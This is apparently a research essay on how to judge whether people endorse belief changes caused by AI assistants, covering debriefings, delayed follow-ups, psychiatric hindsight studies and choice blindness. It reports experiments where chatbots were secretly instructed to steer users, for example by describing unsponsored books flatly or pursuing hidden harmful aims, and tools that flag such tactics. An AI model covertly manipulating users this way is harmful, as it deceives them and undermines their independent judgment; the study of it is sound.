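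The share of people who keep the book also depends on how much cash they are offered. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2, so they lowered the offer to $1, at which about 35% kept the book. At $2, almost nobody in any condition would have appeared to endorse the influence, because people valued the cash more than the book. The keep rate mostly measures how much someone values one eBook.

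The second choice also left out the option that a steered reader would most want, which is a book she had passed over. The assistant persuaded people partly by making the alternatives sound worse. It described books that weren't sponsored flatly and added caveats, and participants more often chose a sponsored book in conversations where this asymmetry was greater. A participant who learns that her book was sponsored still doesn't know that the novel she passed over deserved a better description. Even if she suspects it, she can't switch to that novel, because the researchers offer her only the book she picked or a dollar.

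After the debriefing, 31.8% of the search group and 32.4% of the persuasion group kept their books. Suppose the undisclosed search placement was acceptable and the active persuasion was not. Because the two rates are nearly equal, a decision to keep the book is almost no evidence of which influence produced it, so it should not reassure anyone that the influence was acceptable.

The measure does a little better among people who had kept their book at first. About 92% of them kept it again under search, and 83% did under persuasion. On this evidence, a researcher learns more when someone gives the book up than when someone keeps it again. If the odds that an influence was acceptable start out even, learning that a person kept the book again raises the probability to only 53%, while learning that they gave it up lowers it to about 30%.

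### Better judgment or annoyance

People who gave up their books may have realized that the assistant had exaggerated how well the book suited them. Or they may still have wanted the book but taken the dollar out of annoyance. Salvi and colleagues lean towards annoyance, describing the drop as psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when they sense someone is trying to control them.

The group that saw labels and a warning had already had the chance to learn which books were sponsored and that the chatbot would promote them, so a debriefing that merely repeated this should have changed fewer minds. But their drop was 5.0 points, almost the same as in the other persuasion conditions. The researchers suggest that the full debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI-driven manipulation, gave participants information that the labels had not. "Manipulation" may also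 be a more upsetting word than "sponsored". However, only 39.9% of the labelled group reported noticing any bias, so the debriefing may have been new information to many of them.

People who chose a book that wasn't sponsored would help to separate the two explanations. They learn from the debriefing that the assistant tried and failed to talk them out of their book, which, if anything, gives them reason to value it more. If they gave up their books as often as everyone else, annoyance would be the better explanation. A follow-up could also let participants choose again from neutral descriptions after the debriefing. Someone who now thinks she was steered to the wrong book would pick another, while someone who is only annoyed would have less reason to change.

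However, annoyance can be relevant to endorsement, which partly concerns the method of influence. A person who gives up a book she still wants because she dislikes how the assistant sold it to her is objecting to that method. But her protest and another participant's second thoughts about the plot are both recorded as a dollar. Separate ratings of the book and the sales method would distinguish them.

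### Warnings during the conversation

A debriefing may not give everyone the same clear view of what happened. Smith and colleagues found a persistent difference between the verdicts of two groups who received the same one. They had 488 people seek advice from an assistant secretly pursuing a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged manipulative replies as they appeared, and participants could open a tag to see the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 participants had an ordinary chat window.

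The beliefs of people who saw no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw the warnings. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 7. The researchers then told both groups that they had prompted the assistant to use manipulative tactics, revealed its hidden incentive, and asked for the same ratings again.

| Rating of the advice | No warnings, before → after the reveal | Warnings, before → after the reveal |
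|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

The reveal made both groups more critical, but people who had seen the warnings still rated the advice lower on every item. People without warnings rated the advice higher after the reveal than people with warnings had rated it before the reveal, again on every item, so being told at the end lowered ratings less than being warned along the way.

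This might mean that the influence was still affecting the group without warnings. The assistant had already won them over to some extent, and their favourable impression may have weakened their reaction to the reveal. If so, post-debrief ratings are too high when the influence works, which is a serious defect in a measure of endorsement.

Two other explanations are possible, though. People with DISARM had more information by the end, because they had also seen particular phrases highlighted and explained, while the reveal covered only the assistant's instructions and incentive. They may have rated the advice lower because they understood it better. The advice itself may also have differed, because the researchers had instructed the assistant to back off when a participant resisted, and the warnings may have led people to push back. Outsiders could assess how much the advice differed by rating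 the transcripts without knowing who saw warnings.

Both groups also became less trusting of AI assistants in general. Among people who received no warnings, agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 before the study to 4.52 after the reveal. They had used one assistant that the researchers built to mislead them, which is limited evidence about other assistants. If a debriefing lowers people's opinion of AI assistants in general, that may explain part of any fall in their ratings of the advice.

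Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the original belief again after the reveal. A third 0–100 rating would have shown how much of the 15-point shift remained, which matters more for endorsement than whether the advice now seemed well-rounded.

### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, an effect called belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them false feedback about how well they had done. The researchers then explained that they had chosen the feedback at random before the task. People told they had done well still tended to rate their ability more highly than people told they had done badly.

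In a second form of debriefing, the researchers also described the perseverance effect and how it might be affecting the participants, and the mistaken self-assessments generally disappeared. The usual debriefing covers only the deception, so it may leave part of the influence in place when researchers collect their second measure.

Later experiments suggest why this happens. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people two case histories suggesting either that a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter or that it makes them a worse one. Participants kept believing in the connection after they learned that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggested that thinking up an explanation helped the belief survive. Someone who has worked out why bold firefighters might do well still has that explanation after the case histories are discredited.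 A long conversation with a chatbot gives people many chances to come up with such reasons, and they may not remember where the reasons came from.

The content of the debriefing also matters. In *The Perseverance Effect in the Debriefing Paradigm* (2007), McFarland, Cheam and Buehler found that telling people that the test was bogus, as well as their score, removed the effect of the false score. Someone who knows only that her score was false can still think that the test measures something and that she would have done well on it. But removing a false belief does not always remove the attitude it produced. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson found that false negative claims about a political candidate continued to lower people's opinion of him even when they accepted the correction.

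A belief that survives a debriefing is not necessarily a mistake. The feedback in the 1975 experiment had no evidential value, so any leftover effect was an error. The arguments in the rent-cap case, however, may be good. Learning that a housing company wanted the user to hear them gives her a reason to check them and to look for what the assistant left out, but it doesn't make them unsound. If she is still at 30 after the debriefing, she may be persevering in an error or she may be right.

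Researchers could estimate the size of the problem by including an influence that deserves no weight, such as a fabricated statistic that they retract in the debriefing. Suppose the statistic moves support for the cap by 20 points on average, and 8 points of the change remain after the retraction. The retained share is 0.4, and the retracted statistic justifies none of it. If an honest summary of the evidence has a retained share of 0.5, most of its apparent endorsement could come from the same inertia. If its retained share is 0.9, people are distinguishing the summary from the fabricated statistic. Researchers would still have to debrief these participants properly afterwards, as they have done with a corrective debriefing in studies where an AI talked people into conspiracy theories.

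Disclosure can also make people overcorrect. A participant who has just heard that an experiment was about manipulation can guess that the researchers expect her to reject the change, and people are poor at identifying what influenced them. The user might go from 30 back to 70, discarding a good argument along with the bad ones. Her retained share would then be 0, which looks like total rejection of the influence even if she would have accepted half of it after checking the arguments.

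### Leaving one's data in the study

When a study deceives people and they later let it keep their data, someone could also mistake that for endorsement. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception and let them withdraw their data. Most such studies could therefore report how many people withdrew it. If few did, nearly everyone would seem to have forgiven the researchers.

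Leaving one's data in a study after disclosure is weak evidence of endorsement, mainly because it usually takes no action. A participant who is tired, wants her payment or skims the final page counts as having agreed. The decision can also reflect concerns about the research or privacy. A participant who is angry about the influence might leave her data in so that the results are published, while one who is happy with it might withdraw because she mentioned her health in the chat.

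The people in these studies may also be unusually tolerant of deception. Salvi and colleagues recruited only workers who had consented in advance to studies involving deception, which is ethical but excludes the people most likely to object.

Almost everyone would leave their data in the study whether or not the influence was acceptable. If 99% did so after an acceptable influence and 96% after an unacceptable one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.03, and a participant's failure to withdraw would raise the probability that the influence was acceptable from 50% to less than 51%. A withdrawal would be stronger evidence that the influence was unacceptable, but few participants would withdraw, and some would do so because of privacy concerns.

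For a more relevant behavioural measure, researchers could let the rent-cap user choose, after the debriefing, between finishing the study and spending five minutes on the arguments that the assistant left out. The payment would be the same either way, and neither option would be selected in advance. Choosing to read the arguments would not prove that she rejects the change, since she might only be curious. But the choice would let her act on doubts about the influence itself, and if she gave a second rating after reading, she would have heard both sides.

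## Judgments made after time has passed

Someone who has just learned about a hidden instruction has had only a few minutes to think about it, and she may still be annoyed. Researchers can ask her again days, weeks or months later. This delayed re-evaluation gives her time to reflect, but she may also forget what she used to think, leave the study, or change her mind for reasons unrelated to the AI.

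### Reasons to wait

Pressure and mood affect an immediate answer more than a later one. Right after the conversation about the rent cap, the user may not want to disagree with an assistant that spent half an hour patiently answering her. A month later, this reluctance hardly matters. By then she has probably talked to her neighbours and seen leaflets from the tenants' campaign, so she can compare the assistant's arguments with others. If researchers wait until well after the vote, she may also know what the cap did to her own rent.

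Some evidence suggests that early enthusiasm for an AI system fades. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a goal-setting chatbot with a questionnaire and a control condition, using a standard measure of people's willingness to recommend something. The chatbot's lead over the control was 0.86 standard deviations at first and 0.32 two weeks later. Willingness to recommend reflects satisfaction rather than endorsement, but the same enthusiasm could affect early judgments about an influence. Conformity to other people's opinions may fade even faster. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an earlier finding that it lasts no more than about three days.

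### Persistence and re-evaluation

A change persists if the person still holds the new belief or preference later. A person re-evaluates a change if she reconsiders it and decides whether she accepts it. Researchers can measure persistence by repeating their original question, but to measure re-evaluation they have to ask about the change itself.

If the user still rates her support for the cap at 30 after a month but hasn't thought about it since the conversation, the change has lasted without her re-evaluating it.

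Suppose instead that she learns about the instruction in the first week and rereads the transcript. She checks the assistant's main argument, that the cap would discourage building, and finds it sound. She also decides that the company was entitled to make its case, even in this way. Two weeks later the city exempts new buildings from the cap, and her support rises to 65. The change the assistant made has not persisted, but she still endorses it because she thinks 30 was the right answer to the original proposal. A researcher who only repeated the 0–100 question would conclude that the influence had worn off.

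### What AI studies have measured after a delay

The historical starting point is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In its first study, 774 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. About 60% of them then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, which had instructions to argue against the theory. The others talked to it about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations lasted about eight minutes.

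Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The researchers asked again after 10 days and two months and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points (interval −2.24 to 2.31), so the average belief had probably moved by no more than about two points. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 3 points, and most of that drop remained two months later. Participants may never have noticed this second change, which would make it hard for them to approve or disapprove of it.

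Costello and colleagues use "endorsement" to mean how strongly someone believes a conspiracy theory, and their follow-up repeated those belief ratings. Their methods don't mention asking participants whether they accepted how the AI had changed their minds. Some participants expressed appreciation, but this was during the conversation. Many would plausibly have endorsed the change, since they knew they were talking to an AI and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of its conversations as true. But this is only an inference from the quality of the arguments.

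*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports a lasting change that participants seem not to have noticed. The researchers recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral eight actions were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the actions, a chatbot then spent five minutes trying to move the rating without revealing which way. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four actions, participants chatted about neutral topics. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated all the actions again.

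| Direction of the chatbot's arguments | Participants | Before | Just after | At follow-up | Change from before to follow-up (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 2.27 (2.07 in the abstract) |
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 1.05 |
| None (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | Not significant |

These effects are very large as measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations. The researchers write that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those given just after the conversation.

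The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. To check for this drift, the researchers looked separately at high and low ratings among the control actions. High control ratings did not change during the five-minute chat, so the immediate effect looks real. But they had fallen significantly by the follow-up, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The before-and-after figures for leniency therefore overstate how much of the two-week change came from the chatbot.

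The evidence that participants didn't notice the influence is also indirect. They rated the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one, but a person can find two chatbots equally likable and still know that one is trying to influence them. The follow-up questionnaire, which took about three minutes, repeated the moral ratings but didn't ask whether participants approved of any change in their ratings.

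A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that asked people later whether they regretted or approved of an AI's influence on their beliefs or preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026) comes close. It asked people to look back over five days with a chatbot and say whether sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, whether they regretted it and whether they would do it again. Researchers could easily adapt these questions to ask about changed beliefs.

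*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) tested an AI agent meant to help people reflect, then asked participants how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves. About two thirds of the answers described no change. People who noticed no change would see nothing to approve of or regret, even if they had changed, so researchers would learn little by asking them later whether they approved.

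### Whether psychiatric patients say "thank you"

The longest-running test of retrospective endorsement comes from psychiatry. Many countries allow doctors or courts to keep people in hospital against their will, and one defence is that patients will later be glad of it. Alan Stone, a professor of law and psychiatry at Harvard, called his version of this argument the "thank you" theory in *Mental Health and Law* (1975).

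Jonas Robitscher's review of the book, in *Book Reviews*, quotes Stone's test, which is whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment that produces a known range of results in similar cases. Applying this test does not require asking any patients what they think, and it resembles hypothetical consent more than a later judgment. But its name suggests a prediction about what patients will say afterwards, which other researchers have checked.

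For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed about 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of 198 changed their minds in the other direction.

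The 52% figure overstates the support for the theory because it includes patients who had entered hospital voluntarily despite thinking they didn't need to. Among the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it at the follow-up. Some people also give a different answer the second time for no particular reason. If about nine patients changed their answers this way in each direction, the real shift was 24 of 64, or 38%.

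Patients' ratings of how much others had coerced them and how fairly others had treated them barely changed between the interviews. This is evidence that a better mood alone did not change their minds about needing hospital, since it should have improved these ratings too. The stable ratings also led Gardner and colleagues to doubt the "thank you" label, because they saw little sign that coerced patients were grateful. They quote Alan Wertheimer, who argued that later approval does not cancel a patient's earlier refusal. Later approval may still show that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight.

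Figures from other studies vary widely. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their involuntary admission justified or their treatment beneficial. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, 62.6% of 1,353 patients in ten European countries approved of their admission three months later. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized* describes an English study in which 40% considered their admission justified after a year.

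Dropout makes the English figure very uncertain. The researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients in the first week but only 396 of them a year later, when about 158 thought their admission was justified. If none of the missing patients agreed, the share among all 778 would be 20%, and if all of them agreed, it would be 69%. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses alone don't show whether most patients thought their admission was justified.

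Edelsohn and Hiday (1990), in *Civil Commitment*, also missed many people. They recruited 740 people in North Carolina who had faced hearings about involuntary treatment, but interviewed only 187 of them by telephone six months later. Of those 187, 54% thought that they should have been in hospital. The interviews left out people who were back in hospital, in jail or in a nursing home, and those without a working telephone. The experience had probably turned out worse for many of the people left out.

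The usual reason for trusting a patient's later view of her involuntary admission is that illness impaired her judgment at the time and treatment has since restored it. This applies only to patients who got better. In *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011) found only limited health and social gains on average in the year after involuntary admission. Patients who did recover may also approve of their admission because things turned out well.

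*Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found that patients with good insight were more likely to feel relieved and pleased that they had been in hospital. But in psychiatry "insight" largely means recognizing that you are ill and need treatment. A patient with insight already accepts much of the doctors' case for admitting her, so this result is weak evidence that clearer thinking leads to approval.

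Patients can also accept that they needed help without being grateful for how they got it. In the same South African study, two thirds recognized at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about their admission. *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which 51% of involuntary patients said at follow-up that someone had violated them as a person.

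Katsakou and colleagues interviewed patients about their reasons. Some thought coercion had been necessary because they could not recognize at the time that they needed help. Others thought less coercive care would have worked. A third group was ambivalent, believing that hospital had prevented further harm but that a shorter voluntary stay or care at home might have done the same. A yes-or-no question about whether the admission was right makes these patients combine separate judgments about the treatment and the coercion into one answer.

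The European data also suggest that the method of treatment affects approval. Of the patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7% later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, although the sickest patients may have been the most likely to be forcibly medicated and the least likely to approve.

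Unlike these patients, the user in the rent-cap case was not ill when she gave her original rating, so there is no general reason to think she judges better a month later. She also never objected, because she didn't know about the instruction. The psychiatric results are therefore more useful for showing how people separate an outcome from the method than for predicting how many people would approve of an influence they hadn't noticed.

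### What can go wrong during the delay

People often misremember their earlier beliefs. Edelsohn and Hiday had no record of what their participants had believed at admission, so they asked them to remember. Only 35.3% remembered thinking at the time that they should be in hospital, while 54% thought so six months later. The difference of almost 19 points could be a real shift, or it could come from faulty memory. Similarly, after a few months the user may sincerely say that she always had doubts about the rent cap, and so see no change to endorse or reject.

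Participants also drop out, and their reasons may be related to their opinion of the influence. Suppose half of all participants approve. If 80% of those who approve answer the follow-up, but only 50% of those who disapprove do, the observed approval rate will be 62%. Comparing dropout rates between the treatment and control groups won't necessarily reveal this bias. Costello and colleagues lost similar shares of the two groups by the two-month follow-up, about 32% and 31%, and those who left the treatment group had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed. People could still have left the two groups for different reasons, such as resentment in one and boredom in the other.

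Dropout is less damaging to a measure of persistence than to a measure of approval, because researchers know what the missing participants believed at the start. Costello and colleagues checked their result by assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, and they still found an effect of 12.7 points. They put dropout at 14% for this check but at about a third elsewhere in the paper. Even if a third of participants had reverted, a rough calculation leaves about 11 of the original 16.8 points. Approval has no starting value that researchers can substitute for missing answers, so if about a third of participants drop out, an observed approval rate of 60% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 73%.

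The user may also keep talking to the same assistant. If she visits the housing website every few days, the assistant can repeat its arguments and answer each doubt as it comes up. Her judgment after a month then reflects this further influence as well as her own thinking. In an experiment, researchers can switch the assistant off after the first conversation. In a study of a commercial product, they would have to record later use. Simply comparing heavy and light users would not isolate the effect of continued use, because people who like the assistant's views may use it more. It would be better to randomly choose which participants lose access during the delay.

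Researchers also have no principled way to decide how long to wait before asking. In a study across 11 European countries, involuntary patients were asked whether their admission had been right. The share who said yes ranged from 39% to 71% by country after one month, and from 46% to 86% after three months. Nothing about the patients or the treatment makes the three-month answer the true one. If a conversation with an AI changes a user's view of a rent cap, two weeks may be enough for the mood of the conversation to pass, but the effects on housing supply could take ten years to appear. By then the user will have changed in many other ways.

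A longer delay doesn't always erase first impressions. In the English study, patients who were less satisfied with their treatment in the first week were less likely to consider the admission justified a year later. Since no single interval is correct, researchers can choose several, give a reason for each and report all the results. Choosing them before seeing the data keeps researchers from picking whichever interval makes the influence look best. For the rent cap, they might ask after two weeks, when social pressure should have faded, and again a few months after the vote.

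### A workable design

A better study would record the user's views before any conversation. She would rate her support for the rent cap, write down her reasons and say what evidence would change her mind. The researchers would store this with the transcript and the hidden instruction. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, used existing records in a similar way. They interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia at discharge, then read the patients' charts and interviewed them again about how other people had described their condition. A record in the user's own words would be more useful here, because she couldn't dismiss it as someone else's account of her.

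The researchers would randomly assign participants to talk to the slanted assistant, an assistant that openly summarizes both sides, or one that discusses an unrelated topic. Some people in the third group would change their minds about the cap anyway, because of the news or their friends. Researchers could show these people their old ratings and ask whether they accept the change. If 80% do, an 80% approval rate after the slanted conversation may reflect only a general tendency for people to approve of their current opinions. The comparison would be rough, because people who change their minds without an AI's influence may be unusual.

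At the follow-up, the user would first rate the cap again without seeing her old answer, to measure whether the change in her belief has persisted. She would then read her original reasons, the transcript and the instruction, and write the best case for her old view and the best case for her current one. After that, she would answer separate questions about whether she accepts the new belief, the method and the company's aim.

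Researchers could also use the Decision Regret Scale, a validated set of five questions that *Would I regret being different?* (2025) used to measure regret about imagined choices. They would have to reword the questions, since the user never decided to let a housing company influence her. The prompt to reflect could affect people's answers, so a random half of each group would answer without it.

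Such a study would need many more people than the moral-values experiment. Suppose 70% of participants endorse the change after the open summary and 55% do so after the slanted conversation. Researchers would need about 160 completed follow-ups in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a third of participants drop out, they would need to recruit about 240 per group. They could reduce dropout by paying most of the fee at the end, and send a single question about approval to anyone who doesn't return.

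If researchers wait three months to tell participants about the instruction, some may vote on the basis of a slanted conversation, which would be hard to justify. Researchers could avoid this by using a proposal in a distant city where no participant can vote, or by debriefing everyone immediately and asking for their judgment later. The second approach would show whether annoyance at the disclosure fades, but not how people judge an influence after living with it unknowingly for months.

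## How well people know what changed them

Post-debrief ratings and delayed re-evaluations both depend on what people can report about themselves. To say whether she accepts the fall in her support for the rent cap from 70 to 30, the user needs to know roughly what she thought before, what she thinks now and what changed her mind. People are often wrong about at least one of these. Most of the readers a chatbot steered towards sponsored books noticed no bias, and the people whose moral ratings a chatbot shifted seem not to have noticed either.

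### Invented reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, they asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by describing differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody gave position as a reason.

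Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain their own behaviour usually pick a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. If so, their explanations are right only when the real cause is a plausible one. Suppose a user changes their mind about a rent cap mainly because of the order in which an assistant raised its points. The user would probably still credit its argument about housing supply, because that is a more obvious reason to change one's mind.

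The stockings experiment shows an effect only across the whole group. Some people who took the rightmost pair would have taken it anyway, so nobody can say which of them gave a false explanation. The experiment also had few successors. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no research programme was continuing the work, although the article reporting it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research. Their remedy was a method that can detect when an individual gives reasons for a choice she never made.

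### Swapped photographs

The effect is called choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's recorded choice for another. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, produced it with a card trick:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women, and the participant points to the one she finds more attractive.
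2. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides one across the table. In a swapped trial, this is a hidden second card showing the woman she did not choose.
3. The participant picks up the card and explains her choice while looking at it.

Each of 120 people saw 15 pairs of faces, and the researchers swapped the faces in three of the pairs. After the researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. Participants noticed 13% of them at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and saw two quite different faces noticed no more than 27%.

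The researchers then interviewed everyone, first asking what they thought of the experiment and finally describing the trick. Anyone who now claimed to have noticed something could pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting every such claim raised the total to at most 26%. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked people who had noticed nothing whether they would notice such a swap, and 84% said yes.

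Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations for unswapped ones. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. Other explanations fitted only the face they had chosen, so some people still had access to their real reasons while holding the wrong photograph.

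A quick choice between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, though, and they have no reason to remember it.

### Swapped moral and political opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the method on opinions people were more likely to care about. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

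A slip of paper lightly glued to the first page held the original statements. When the participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions, so that "forbidden" might now read "permitted" beside the same rating. The experimenter then asked her to read aloud three statements, two of which had been reversed, and explain her ratings.

People noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed controversies at the time. Counting the cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong, they caught a little under half of the reversals overall, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Just over half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who didn't know that view. The reversals they missed had moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points, more than half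 the length of the scale.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a swap changes what people later believe in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further if they had also been made to give arguments for those answers.

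That result complicates measuring endorsement, because asking the user why she now opposes the cap may strengthen her opposition.

The effect on behaviour is less certain. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, a Swedish study from 2013, found that reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. In an Argentine experiment, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), none of the participants who initially intended to vote for one of the presidential candidates changed their minds.

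Detection rates also differ widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), researchers altered people's ratings of how sympathetic they found someone. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), researchers altered people's answers about events in a film.

| Study | What the researchers swapped | Number of swaps | Share that people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
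| Johansson and colleagues | Choices between faces | 354 | 13% at the time, at most 26% by any measure |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions | 271 | 41% at the time, just under half in total |
| *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* | Sympathy ratings | 264 | 40.5% |
| *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* | Political opinions | 131 | 40% |
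| *Self-delivered misinformation* | Answers about a film | 161 | 61% |

The famous finding is that people rarely notice swapped faces. They notice swaps of their own opinions three or four times as often, but still commonly miss half or more of them.

### Swapped AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the procedure on a task that AI companies use to train their models, in which people compare two AI responses and choose the better one. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

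One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that answer for its specific and accurate information.

This participant is not typical, as a breakdown of the 200 justifications shows:

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
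|---|---|---|
| Content from the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Content from the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |
| A statement that the response was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |

Participants defended the substituted text in only about a fifth of their justifications. More than a third of the justifications fit the response the participant had actually chosen, even though the participant didn't object that the text in front of them was a different one. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that people make up their reasons nine times out of ten.

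There are other reasons for caution. This is one small study by a single author, and language models did most of the coding, although Wu checked the classifications by hand. Participants who criticized the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one counted as not noticing the swap. The confidence interval of 86% to 94% is too narrow because it assumes the 200 swaps were independent, but 11 people made all 18 detections. Participants also may not have cared which response was better, since their choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

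### Misremembered beliefs

People who have changed their minds can misjudge the change because they no longer hold the earlier belief and have to rely on memory. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams asked people how effective they thought spanking was as discipline. In a later session, the participants read a one-sided text about spanking, gave their current belief and tried to recall their earlier one. They tended to recall it as closer to their current belief than it had been, so those who had changed their minds underestimated how much their beliefs had changed.

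The rent-cap user might remember her starting point as 45 when it was 70. She would then decide whether she accepts a 15-point drop, and nothing would prompt her to ask what caused the other 25 points.

An experiment on AI writing assistants happened to produce the same error. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly set it up to favour one side. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

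At the end of the study, participants said what they had thought of social media before it began. Their recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant they had used, although random assignment should have made the groups' average answers about the same. The same assistants moved people's current opinions by about 20% of a standard deviation in each direction. Measuring change by subtracting the remembered opinion from the current one would therefore have missed between roughly a third and two thirds of the effect, depending on which groups the 14% compares.

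### Felt and measured influence

In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 45% of people who had written with the assistant that favoured social media said in the later survey that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. But when asked directly about the assistant's influence, only 34% of people whose assistant favoured their view, and 20% of those whose assistant favoured the opposite view, agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. Most people described its suggestions as balanced and reasonable, including more than half of those whose assistant favoured the opposite view.

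These figures can't establish that people underestimated the assistant's influence. A gap of ten percentage points could arise if one person in ten changed their answer, and more than one in ten reported being influenced. But nobody knows whether the people who reported influence were the ones who changed their answers. People who already agreed with the assistant reported more influence, even though their opinions had less room to change. They also accepted more of its suggestions, so many of them may have meant that it helped them write.

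Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two more experiments with biased autocomplete suggestions, on other social issues. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias or of its effect on them.

People did better in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, where they reported more influence, on average, when their beliefs had shifted more. The 304 participants rated their belief in a claim, read an AI response, rated the claim again and then rated how much the AI had influenced them from 0 to 100. On factual claims, beliefs moved an average of 15.4 points towards the AI's position, and influence ratings averaged 66.6. On matters of opinion, the averages were 10.9 and 54.5. More detailed responses also produced larger shifts and higher influence ratings.

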